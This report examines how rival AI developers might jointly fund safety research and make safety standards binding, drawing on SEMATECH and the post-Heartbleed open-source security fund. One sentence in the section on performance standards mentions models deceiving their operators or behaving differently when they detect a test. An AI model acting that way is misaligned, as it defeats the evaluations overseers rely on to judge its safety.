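# Funding Shared AI Safety Research and Setting AI Safety Standards

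## Why safety research and standards are shared, and what makes a standard binding

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and competing developers share it by funding it together or giving one another access to the results. An AI safety standard is a published document in which a recognised group sets requirements or methods for these systems. Both matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies compete for customers, engineers and chips, but a serious accident with one company's model could expose all of them to lawsuits, public distrust and hurried legislation.

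Every developer therefore has a reason to want good safety research and rules that everyone follows, but little reason to pay for research that rivals will use or to obey a costly rule alone. Other industries have faced the same problem before. Chipmakers pooled money for research, card networks wrote security rules into their contracts, and nuclear operators set up a body to inspect their plants.

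### Research that rivals can share

Rivals can share the results of pre-competitive research without giving up what they compete on. One example in AI is the dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can, for instance, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a company's network. When developers each build their own test, they duplicate work and get results that nobody can compare. Another example is a common format for incident reports, which lets one company learn from a failure at another. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to inspect the computations inside a model, are a third example, at least while they serve mainly to find faults.

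*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists further candidates for sharing, including pooled computing power for safety work and models that developers build jointly for evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic set a modest precedent in 2025, when each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, which Felstead considers a shortcoming because testing before release can still change what is released.

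The boundary between safety research and competitive work is often unclear. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a way to make it follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A test of hacking ability measures both a danger and a skill that a security company would pay for. An interpretability tool that reveals why a model fails may help its owner build a better model. In such cases developers can often share part of the work, such as the design of a test but not the scores of an unreleased model. Some details are better shared within a small closed group than published, because attackers could use them. Suspicion is stronger between countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that some experts think cooperating with a rival state on AI can pose unacceptable risks.

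Companies also tell each other less when they fear the consequences. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or competitive losses.

US antitrust law is one source of that fear. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits plaintiffs to actual rather than triple damages. A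 2004 amendment extended the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a pact under which one developer's failed safety test halts training at all the others could be illegal unless a law requires the halt. Joint research and standard-writing are therefore legally safer than a joint slowdown, though Felstead thinks uncertainty alone can deter even collaborations that would survive in court. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

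### Why each developer waits for the others to pay

Suppose a safety study costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of four developers. Its total value is 16, so the group gains if the study goes ahead. No developer will fund it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 4. If all four split the bill, each pays 2.5 and has a net gain of 1.5. But a developer that lets the other three pay can still use the results, and gains the full 4.

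| Developers paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | – |

The four developers together gain 6 in every row, so they disagree only about who pays. Once the study is certain to happen, a developer always does better by free riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. Three developers can still fund the study at a profit, so each may decline to pay and hope the other three will. If two decline, the other two would lose money by funding it, so the study never takes place.

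Most research has no fixed price, so a developer can choose how much to spend. At the same ratio, each unit of spending returns 0.4 units to each of the four developers. The spender has a net loss of 0.6 units, while the group has a net gain of 0.6, so a purely self-interested developer spends nothing, whatever the others do.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had people play this game for money in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. By the last round, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing. In a second version, players saw what the others had each given and could then pay to reduce another player's earnings, by ten percent for each penalty point. Many did, though a self-interested player never would,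 and average contributions held at between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens. In groups whose membership stayed the same, 82.5 percent of players gave everything in the final round.

In two additional sessions, Fehr and Gächter showed players the individual contributions without letting them punish anyone, and contributions were no higher than before. This is discouraging for schemes that rely only on publishing who has paid. But the comparison with companies is loose. The players punished out of anger, which may move a corporate board less, and companies that jointly punish a rival risk an antitrust suit.

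Compulsory dues solve the problem in the worked example. If each developer must pay 2.5, each ends up 1.5 ahead and none can stay out. But someone needs the power to collect the dues, and collection costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as exchanging one free rider problem for another, more tolerable one.

Reserving the results for members also works in theory. An outsider then gains nothing, so joining is worth 1.5 more than staying out. Economists use the term club goods for goods that many can use at once but that the supplier can withhold from those who don't pay. With safety research, however, a developer without access to a safety method may release a more dangerous model, and the other companies and the public share the damage. A better suited approach is one the economist Mancur Olson proposed in 1965, which is to attach private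 side benefits to a collective effort, as when a union offers its members cheaper insurance. A research body could publish its safety findings to everyone and reserve early access, training or committee seats for those who pay.

A public subsidy can also make the study worth funding for a single developer. If a government pays 7 of the 10, a developer will pay the remaining 3 for a study worth 4 to it. Any subsidy above 6 has the same effect. The developers might also sign pledges that take effect only if all four sign. Each then does better by signing, because refusing would stop the study. But the threat to cancel it is hard to believe, because the other three would still profit by going ahead without the developer that refused.

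Cooperation is easier in small groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the cost to the rest. There are few frontier AI developers, so their situation is closer to that of the two neighbours.

Obeying a safety rule is also a contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes giving up resources for a common good from restraining one's own conduct for it, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. A developer that delays a release to run extra tests is restraining its conduct. It alone bears the loss from the delay, while everyone shares the gain in safety. When OpenAI presented a paper on the subject, it said that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will too.

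Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this form of the problem with three developers who each decide how much computing power to devote to making models more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning the market but raises the risk of catastrophe for all three. In the baseline case, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Requiring all three to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to about 54 percent.

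These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the developers race at the speed assumed.

### What a standard can specify

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, uses the international definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use.

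| Type of standard | What it covers | Software example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | A result that the product must achieve | Web Content Accessibility Guidelines: ordinary text must contrast with its background by at least 4.5 to 1 | A limit on how often a model gives usable help with a weapon |
| Test method | How to measure something | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4: techniques for designing software tests | The tools and number of attempts a model gets in a hacking test |
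| Process | How an organisation does its work | ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207: processes from a program's first requirements to its retirement | Who must approve a release, and on what evidence |
| Interoperability | How separate systems exchange data | ISO/IEC 21778: the JSON data format | A common format for incident reports |

Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible. For a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the manufacturer may use any material that passes. A design standard that requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter rules out steel, even if steel works better. For AI, the same reasoning favours limits on what a model does over instructions on how to build it, since methods change quickly.

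A performance standard needs a reliable test, however. Engineers know how to measure water pressure, but they have no equally settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its operators, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Committees can agree on a process much sooner than on such a test, so they usually produce a management-system standard. This covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its product performs, so a company can follow it carefully and still release an unsafe model.

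### From a standard to a certificate

A buyer can know that a standard exists without knowing who follows it. Conformity assessment is any check that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The maker (first-party), a customer (second-party) or an independent body (third-party) can carry out the check.

When a developer wants to show that its model meets a standard on dangerous capabilities, a laboratory tests the model, and auditors may also examine the company's records. Someone then reviews this evidence, decides whether the model meets the requirements and issues a statement of that decision. The statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the developer issues it, and certification if an outside body issues it in writing. Because products change after the first check, a scheme may add surveillance, meaning repeated checks while the certificate remains valid.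 An AI model that its developer updates every few weeks would need these checks often.

Accreditation bodies assess the certifiers that assess developers. The *Glossary* of the US information site StandardsPortal defines accreditation as a third-party attestation of a body's competence to carry out specific assessment tasks. Testing laboratories, for example, demonstrate their competence by meeting ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratories.

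A certificate shows only that a product met a particular standard. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot that passes may still be unsafe if the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. The result also depends on the assessor's impartiality. ISO (2020) added "impartiality" and "independence" as separate terms when it revised its vocabulary for conformity assessment. Both are hard to secure in AI, where an evaluator may rely on the developer for its fee and access to the model.

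### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties.

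A voluntary standard becomes binding when someone attaches a consequence to ignoring it. This is commonly done through contracts, procurement requirements, laws that refer to the standard, liability for negligence, insurance and conditions of association membership.

A contract can make a standard binding by making compliance a condition of doing business. A cloud provider, for instance, could write a safety standard into its terms for AI developers, and a developer that failed to comply might owe damages or lose the service. This needs no legislation and works best when the company setting the terms controls something others cannot do without. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the company can overlook a breach by a valuable customer.

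A large buyer can apply the same pressure through procurement. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140, a government security standard. A vendor that wants the government's business must therefore meet the standard, although private buyers may ignore it. The pressure depends on the buyer's share of the vendor's sales, which may be small for a company with a billion users.

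Lawmakers and regulators can give a standard legal effect by referring to it. Some regulations make compliance compulsory, while others offer a legal advantage to those who comply, as the European Union does through its presumption of conformity. In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical. *The ABCs of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009) discusses what this means for the agencies. Citing a standard in law extends it to companies that would never volunteer to follow it. It can also tie them to an old edition, because a regulation that cites a particular version may need a formal amendment before a newer one counts.

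Negligence law can give a standard weight even if no legislature or customer has adopted it. After an accident, a court considers what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a published standard is evidence of that, though not conclusive. In 1928, two American tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but in the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932 a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, because an entire industry can be less careful than it should be. AI developers therefore could not count on a weak industry standard to protect them in court. Courts impose liability only after the harm, however, and the injured party must prove what caused it.

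Insurers have a reason to act earlier. They can refuse cover to a company that ignores a standard, or charge it more. Chicago fire insurers helped finance the electrical-testing bureau that William Merrill founded in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories, now a major product certifier. Those insurers could estimate risk from the many fires that had already happened. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and the worst losses could exceed what any insurer can pay, so insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms.

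An association can also make compliance a condition of membership and expel those who refuse. How much this matters depends on what an expelled member loses. A US securities broker generally needs to belong to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, to deal with the public. A chemical company, by contrast, can keep selling chemicals after it leaves its trade association.

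## SEMATECH: rival chipmakers paying for common research

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, was a research consortium that competing US chipmakers formed in 1987. Members paid annual dues, sent engineers to a shared plant in Austin, Texas, and brought the results back to their own companies. The US government roughly matched their contributions for about eight years. Economists have since tried to determine whether the members did more research as a result or paid less for it.

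### A common rival and a change in the law

SEMATECH began as a response to Japanese competition. Mayer (1989), in *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, a report for the federal council that reviewed the project, describes the US industry's rapid decline. Between 1981 and 1986, the world market share of US companies that made chips for sale fell from 57 to 43 percent. By 1986 only two of them still produced DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. US makers of chipmaking equipment held 70 percent of their market in 1982 and 59 percent in 1987. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japan ahead in 12 and the United States in five. It considered it unacceptable for US weapons to depend increasingly on foreign chips.

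The industry's trade association set up a task force in September 1986, and SEMATECH became a non-profit corporation the following August. Its 14 members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of US chipmaking capacity. The consortium admitted only US-owned companies and turned away Japanese-owned applicants in 1988.

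A few years earlier, working together would have been legally riskier for the companies. *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*, a short history by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, credits the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 with making the consortium possible. Under the Act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason and consider its effects on competition in research.

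A venture that also wants protection from triple damages must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing its agreement, naming its members and describing its aims. The government publishes a notice in the Federal Register, but the agencies do not approve the venture. If someone later wins a lawsuit over conduct within the scope of the notification, the venture owes only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. For a proven loss of $10 million, the basic award falls from $30 million to $10 million.

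Competitors and customers can still sue, and the government can still ask a court to stop a venture. The Act also does not protect rivals that exchange information about prices, costs or sales beyond what the research requires. SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips, and its by-laws prohibited it from considering how members developed, marketed or priced their own chips. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A joint production venture gets the limit on damages only if its main facilities are in the United States and its owners are American or come from countries whose antitrust laws treat US companies fairly.

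### What each member paid

In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to support SEMATECH, with an expected $100 million a year for five years. The members had to provide at least half of the budget, which was about $200 million. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, took over supervision in April 1988. Before releasing money, it made the consortium promise a detailed operating plan and spend at least a fifth of its budget on outside research. Texas and the city of Austin added incentives worth $68 million over the life of the project. By the end of 1991 the members had contributed $393 million and DARPA $370 million, according to *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (General Accounting Office, 1992), a review by Congress's auditor.

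Each member owed 1 percent of its previous year's semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum applied to members with sales below $100 million, and the maximum to those with sales above $1.5 billion. A company that made electronic equipment could pay based on the value of the chips it bought instead.

| Member | Semiconductor sales | 1 percent of sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
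|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $40 million | $0.4 million | $1 million | 2.5% |
| Middling | $600 million | $6 million | $6 million | 1% |
| Large | $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5% |

The small member pays five times as large a share of its sales as the large one. SEMATECH defended this as a matter of equality. Each member had one vote on the board, and the cap kept the largest from dominating the consortium by paying for most of it. The floor kept companies from joining for a token sum and benefiting from research the others had funded.

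SEMATECH's $1 million minimum fee also kept small companies out. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (General Accounting Office, 1992) draws on interviews with executives at ten chipmakers that had not joined, most of whom said their companies were too small to afford the fee. They had gained little from the research, though half thought SEMATECH was helping the US industry's competitive position at least moderately. The report suggested a cheaper associate membership with access to parts of the programme, such as workshops and technical papers.

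Other rules dealt with companies that might wait to see whether the project worked. Members signed up for four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A latecomer owed back dues for every year since the founding, so even a company on the minimum rate that joined after four years would have owed $4 million before its first regular payment. This removed the advantage of waiting but also made joining late very unattractive. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to abolish back dues but had not changed the agreement because no serious applicant had appeared.

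### Engineers and ownership of the results

Much of what a chipmaker knows about manufacturing is hard to write down, so SEMATECH relied on employees of its member companies to pass it on. The General Accounting Office (1989), in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities*, counted 181 of these employees working at the consortium, usually for two years. Each member had sent between 3 and 27, largely in proportion to its dues. By 1991 there were 219, and they made up nearly 60 percent of the technical staff.

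Because companies might fear losing their best engineers to the consortium, SEMATECH agreed not to hire anyone permanently without the employer's consent. One senior engineer said that his company screened seven applicants for each one it put forward, though a company might have been tempted to send people it could spare. When the auditors interviewed 19 engineers who had returned to their employers, 14 rated the experience valuable or very valuable. Outside companies could buy the improved machines but had no engineers who had spent two years learning to run them, and executives at member companies told the auditors that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through personal contact.

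Two members, IBM and AT&T, each contributed a memory chip and the engineering support to make it, so the Austin plant could start with a working production process. SEMATECH used the chips only as test cases for studying manufacturing, while its members continued to compete on chip design, price and sales.

SEMATECH held the patents on its inventions, and members could use them freely. The Defense Department could use the technology in its own chip plants and pass it to contractors for military work, but not for commercial sale. At first, members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years, after which other US companies could license it for a nominal royalty. Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year.

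These club goods gave companies a reason to pay, but the exclusivity hurt the equipment makers, who needed customers around the world to recover their costs. A year was a long time in an industry where a six-month lead was considered substantial. In 1991 SEMATECH dropped the one-year ban, allowing the manufacturers to sell to anyone, including Japanese chipmakers. Members kept the right to order and receive new machines first. By the mid-1990s SEMATECH had also dropped its two-year hold on technical knowledge. The president of VLSI Research, a market research company, warned that non-members would free ride unless membership brought a specific advantage.

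### The turn to equipment suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, mainly on a plant where engineers would develop and demonstrate better ways of making chips. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced plants from US suppliers. At that level, the suppliers might not survive, which would leave the chipmakers dependent on machines from Japan, the country they were trying to catch up with.

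The consortium accordingly shifted money to projects with equipment makers. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) cites a trade-press account that this spending rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. SEMATECH reduced its work on manufacturing processes and stopped work on the assembly and packaging of finished chips. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of its expensive new plant's capacity. The General Accounting Office concluded that a proper study of the suppliers at the outset might have led to a cheaper plant and an earlier start on the most important projects.

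The new agenda suited a group of rivals partly because every chipmaker needed reliable machines but preferred to keep its own way of using them secret. Joint work with suppliers also led to common methods of measurement. SEMATECH wrote a procedure for testing whether a new machine met its specifications and a model for calculating its full cost, including the wafers it spoiled. At least eight of the 13 members that answered the auditors' questions had adopted the cost model. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once to satisfy requests from different chipmakers. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems and made the top ten the standard system, which cut development time by nine months.

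Members that had joined for the original programme were less pleased. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. According to press reports, AT&T gave notice in early 1994 that it might leave too. All three companies that left complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced processes to giving cash to equipment companies. Harris and LSI Logic had wanted help with raising yields (the share of working chips on each wafer) and cutting costs in their existing plants. Each company had an equal vote, but they could not stop the change because most of the board supported it.

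### Did members do more research?

The US industry recovered after 1987, and SEMATECH received part of the credit. VLSI Research estimated that the gap in average yields between Japanese and US chipmakers narrowed from 15 percentage points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. But the dollar also fell sharply in these years, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where US companies were strong. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

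The members' judgements were mixed. Six of the 13 that replied to the General Accounting Office in 1992 said they were at least breaking even on their contributions. Another two had first done so in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic reported disappointing returns, and three companies gave no overall verdict. Intel reportedly believed that its contributions of about $17 million a year had saved it $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency. Such estimates depend on a company's guess about how it would have fared without the consortium.

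Irwin and Klenow looked for a more objective measure in company accounts. They used annual figures from 1970 to 1993 for 71 US semiconductor companies, including six SEMATECH members. They compared research and development (R&D) spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, before and after the consortium began. They adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide swings.

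Members' R&D rose from an average of 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but at non-members it rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After the adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered a company's R&D by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 percent of sales came to about $300 million, or 9 percent of the R&D of all the companies in the sample. The members' R&D figures include their SEMATECH dues, so they must have cut spending at their own laboratories by even more. The effects on investment and productivity were too uncertain to say much about.

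Irwin and Klenow had set out to test two explanations of why companies join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members bind themselves to fund research that benefits everyone and that none would fund alone, so their spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, they stop repeating one another's work, so it should fall. They express the second idea in a formula for a member's effective R&D, the amount that actually adds to its knowledge:

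effective R&D = own R&D + θ × (1 + λ) × all members' dues

Here λ is the government's contribution for each dollar of dues, and θ is the value to one member of a dollar spent at SEMATECH, relative to a dollar spent in its own laboratory. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches their dues (λ = 1). SEMATECH's budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If θ is 0.1, its research replaces work that would have cost each member 2.8 percent of sales. After paying dues, each member spends 1.8 percent of sales less on research and knows just as much.

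Private spending may also fall because public money replaces it. Suppose ten companies each plan to spend $2 million testing the same machine. If they run one test together and split the bill, their combined spending falls from $20 million to $2 million, eliminating only duplicate tests. If the government then pays half the bill, private spending falls by another $1 million, but no additional research takes place. Company accounts would show the total fall of $19 million, but not how much came from each cause. To separate the two, an economist would also need to know what research the companies did and what they would have done without the subsidy.

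A joint fund might make AI safety research more efficient without producing more of it. If developers cut spending on their own safety teams by the amount they contributed to the fund, the total amount of research would not increase unless they spent the savings on new projects.

### Doubts about the estimate

Irwin and Klenow concluded that their results favoured sharing over commitment. They added that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating should be willing to do so without one. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) disputed both their numbers and their reasoning.

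They obtained some of the original data and found serious errors. The published table had swapped the results for R&D as a share of sales with those for R&D as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a reduction of 1.04 percentage points, came out at 0.01 when they reran it. Many companies in the sample were also poor comparisons for the six members, which all manufactured a broad range of chips. Ten of the non-members designed chips but did not make them, and 12 were not directly involved in chip production.

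When Flamm and Wang kept only companies that made integrated circuits and gave more weight to larger ones, membership still appeared to lower R&D, by about 1.5 percent of sales at first and 2.3 percent in the long run. Without the weighting, the effect was smaller and they could not distinguish it from zero. Adding 46 companies and extending the data to 1998 made the estimates less precise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' R&D somewhat, but they had doubts about the whole method.

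Flamm and Wang's objections to the reasoning do not depend on the data. One is that joint research can make further private research worthwhile. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose two companies each need $6 million of preliminary research before they can spend $4 million on a product that would earn $8 million. Alone, each would spend $10 million to earn $8 million, so neither starts. If they share the preliminary research, each spends $7 million and both go ahead, which raises total R&D from nothing to $14 million. Flamm and Wang also point out that an invention can be worth more to society than to the company that pays for it, even if no rival copies it. A subsidy may therefore be justified even when companies join only to avoid duplication.

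Two other studies that they summarise were more favourable to SEMATECH. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of projects that the consortium had completed by April 1993. They counted benefits that companies could not quantify as zero, so they probably understated the return, but they relied on companies that had never tracked those benefits systematically. John Horrigan studied share prices around SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly at members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made chips and built computers with them, but barely moved at companies such as Intel that mainly sold chips. Shares in some non-members also rose, which suggests that part of the benefit went to companies outside the consortium. None of this work estimates SEMATECH's value to the public, which also paid for it.

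### After the subsidy

In 1992 DARPA proposed cutting its contribution from $100 million to $80 million a year and then making SEMATECH compete for the money with universities and individual companies. Ten of the 12 remaining members told or indicated to the General Accounting Office that they would not pay more to fill the gap. Congress had set no test for when support should end, and in 1993 it renewed the funding. A year later SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy, which ended in fiscal year 1996.

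Flamm and Wang report that the members then increased their funding of the consortium, although most had said they would not continue it. The consortium also opened to foreign companies, first for a project on larger wafers and then as full members of International SEMATECH, which by the early 2000s had eight US members and five from abroad. Flamm and Wang regard the members' willingness to pay as the only certain evidence that many of them found SEMATECH worth its cost. When the members chose to keep paying, however, the plant already existed and the companies had worked together for years. DARPA maintained that federal money had been critical in 1987, when many experts thought the chipmakers could not cooperate.

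## Paying for shared open-source security after Heartbleed

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change without paying. Rival companies often build products on the same small piece of it, and each can leave its upkeep to the others. SEMATECH charged its members compulsory dues, but the funds that technology companies have set up for open-source security since 2014 rely on voluntary contributions. The largest appeals for money have followed well-publicised failures.

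### A missing check in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Its "heartbeat" function lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. Versions released from March 2012 did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the character along with whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private keys that protect a site's encrypted traffic. The fix made OpenSSL ignore any message shorter than its stated length.

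An engineer at Google found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in March 2014, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. OpenSSL published a fix on April 7. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. They could not be more precise because many sites installed the fix before anyone could scan them. They found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attempts to exploit the flaw began within a day and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Nearly two months after the announcement, 3 percent of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable.

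Two developers did most of the work on OpenSSL, which received about $2,000 a year in donations. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, that would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, and OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code. The project's foundation also sold consulting at $250 an hour, but customers mostly paid for new features rather than reviews of old code. The foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out.

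After the announcement, around 200 people donated some $9,000 in a week, mostly in sums of $5 or $10. eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* reported that the foundation's president, Steve Marquess, said such donations would be nowhere near enough even if they continued permanently.

### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

On April 24, 2014, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Linux operating system and other shared software, announced a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) names 12 founding backers: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and VMware, the cloud providers Rackspace and Amazon Web Services, and the hardware makers Intel, Cisco, Dell, NetApp and Fujitsu. Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce joined in May.

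According to eWeek, the fund asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years. At that rate, seventeen companies would provide $5.1 million, close to the $5.4 million that Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported at the end of May. The fund asked Google and the much smaller Rackspace for the same amount, a tenth of the minimum that SEMATECH had charged. Each contributor got a seat on the steering committee, and so a say in where the money went, but everyone could use the improved software.

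The committee chose projects with advice from seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Matthew Green and the Linux developer Ted Ts'o. It started with OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement (Linux Foundation, 2014). In October it invited other projects to apply. Applicants had to explain why the internet depended on their software and how they would use the money. By June 2015 the initiative had more than 20 corporate backers and was giving nearly $500,000 to three more projects.

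These early choices depended heavily on expert judgement and on who applied. In 2015 the initiative published a census that scored widely installed programs for risk. A program scored higher if it had few recent contributors, a history of vulnerabilities or direct exposure to the internet. It also scored higher if it was written in C or C++, languages in which errors like Heartbleed are easy to make. In 2022 Harvard researchers and the Linux Foundation published a second census, which ranked libraries by how often they appeared in scans of companies' own applications.

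The 2022 method gives better evidence of what companies depend on, but it does not measure how much a project needs help. A popular library with 20 paid developers can rank above a slightly less popular one that a single volunteer maintains. Nearly four years after the Log4j flaw of 2021, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that finding and helping vital projects with very few maintainers was still a major challenge.

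### What changed at OpenSSL

The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the project had 15 members. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) describes how they reorganised the work. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no release plan and was still supporting a version from 2005. The initiative helped pay for the team's first face-to-face meeting, where members drafted policies on security, coding style and releases. From then on, each version had an end-of-support date. A core member had to approve every change to the code, and the project later required two approvals.

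Changes to the code rose from about 46 a month to about 169. The team removed obsolete features, simplified the remaining code and wrote many more automatic tests. Walden also counted the vulnerabilities that the project disclosed and averaged their severity on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Period | Vulnerabilities | Per year | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
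| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

The number of known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL rose sharply once the project had funding, because more people were looking for them. All but five of the 91 found in 2014–2016 were in code written before Heartbleed. In 2017–2019 the annual number was close to the average of 7.0 in the four years before Heartbleed, but the flaws were less severe. Walden concludes that a low count may only show that nobody is searching, and suggests judging a project by its activity and working practices instead.

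The initiative was not the only possible cause of OpenSSL's improvement. Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL publicity, volunteers and other donations, and Walden had no similar project without funding to compare it with. The security audit that the initiative commissioned reported several potential bugs, but only one of OpenSSL's published vulnerability reports credits the auditors. In all sixteen reports that specify the technique that exposed the flaw, it was fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the software large amounts of malformed input. Nine of these reports came from a free testing service run by Google. Google had also made its own version of OpenSSL for Android and Chrome, so it was paying to repair the shared library while reducing its own dependence on it.

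Evidence from other projects is weaker. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* examined whether better-funded projects are more secure, rating the most downloaded Python and JavaScript packages by an automated score of their security practices. Tidelift, which pays maintainers and was one of the funding sources in the study, quotes its finding of a moderate correlation between funding and security, based on evidence "of only moderate strength". The score does not count successful attacks, and the correlation may exist because well-run projects attract more money. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) cites research suggesting that a program's growing size and complexity may matter more for its security than the number of people working on it.

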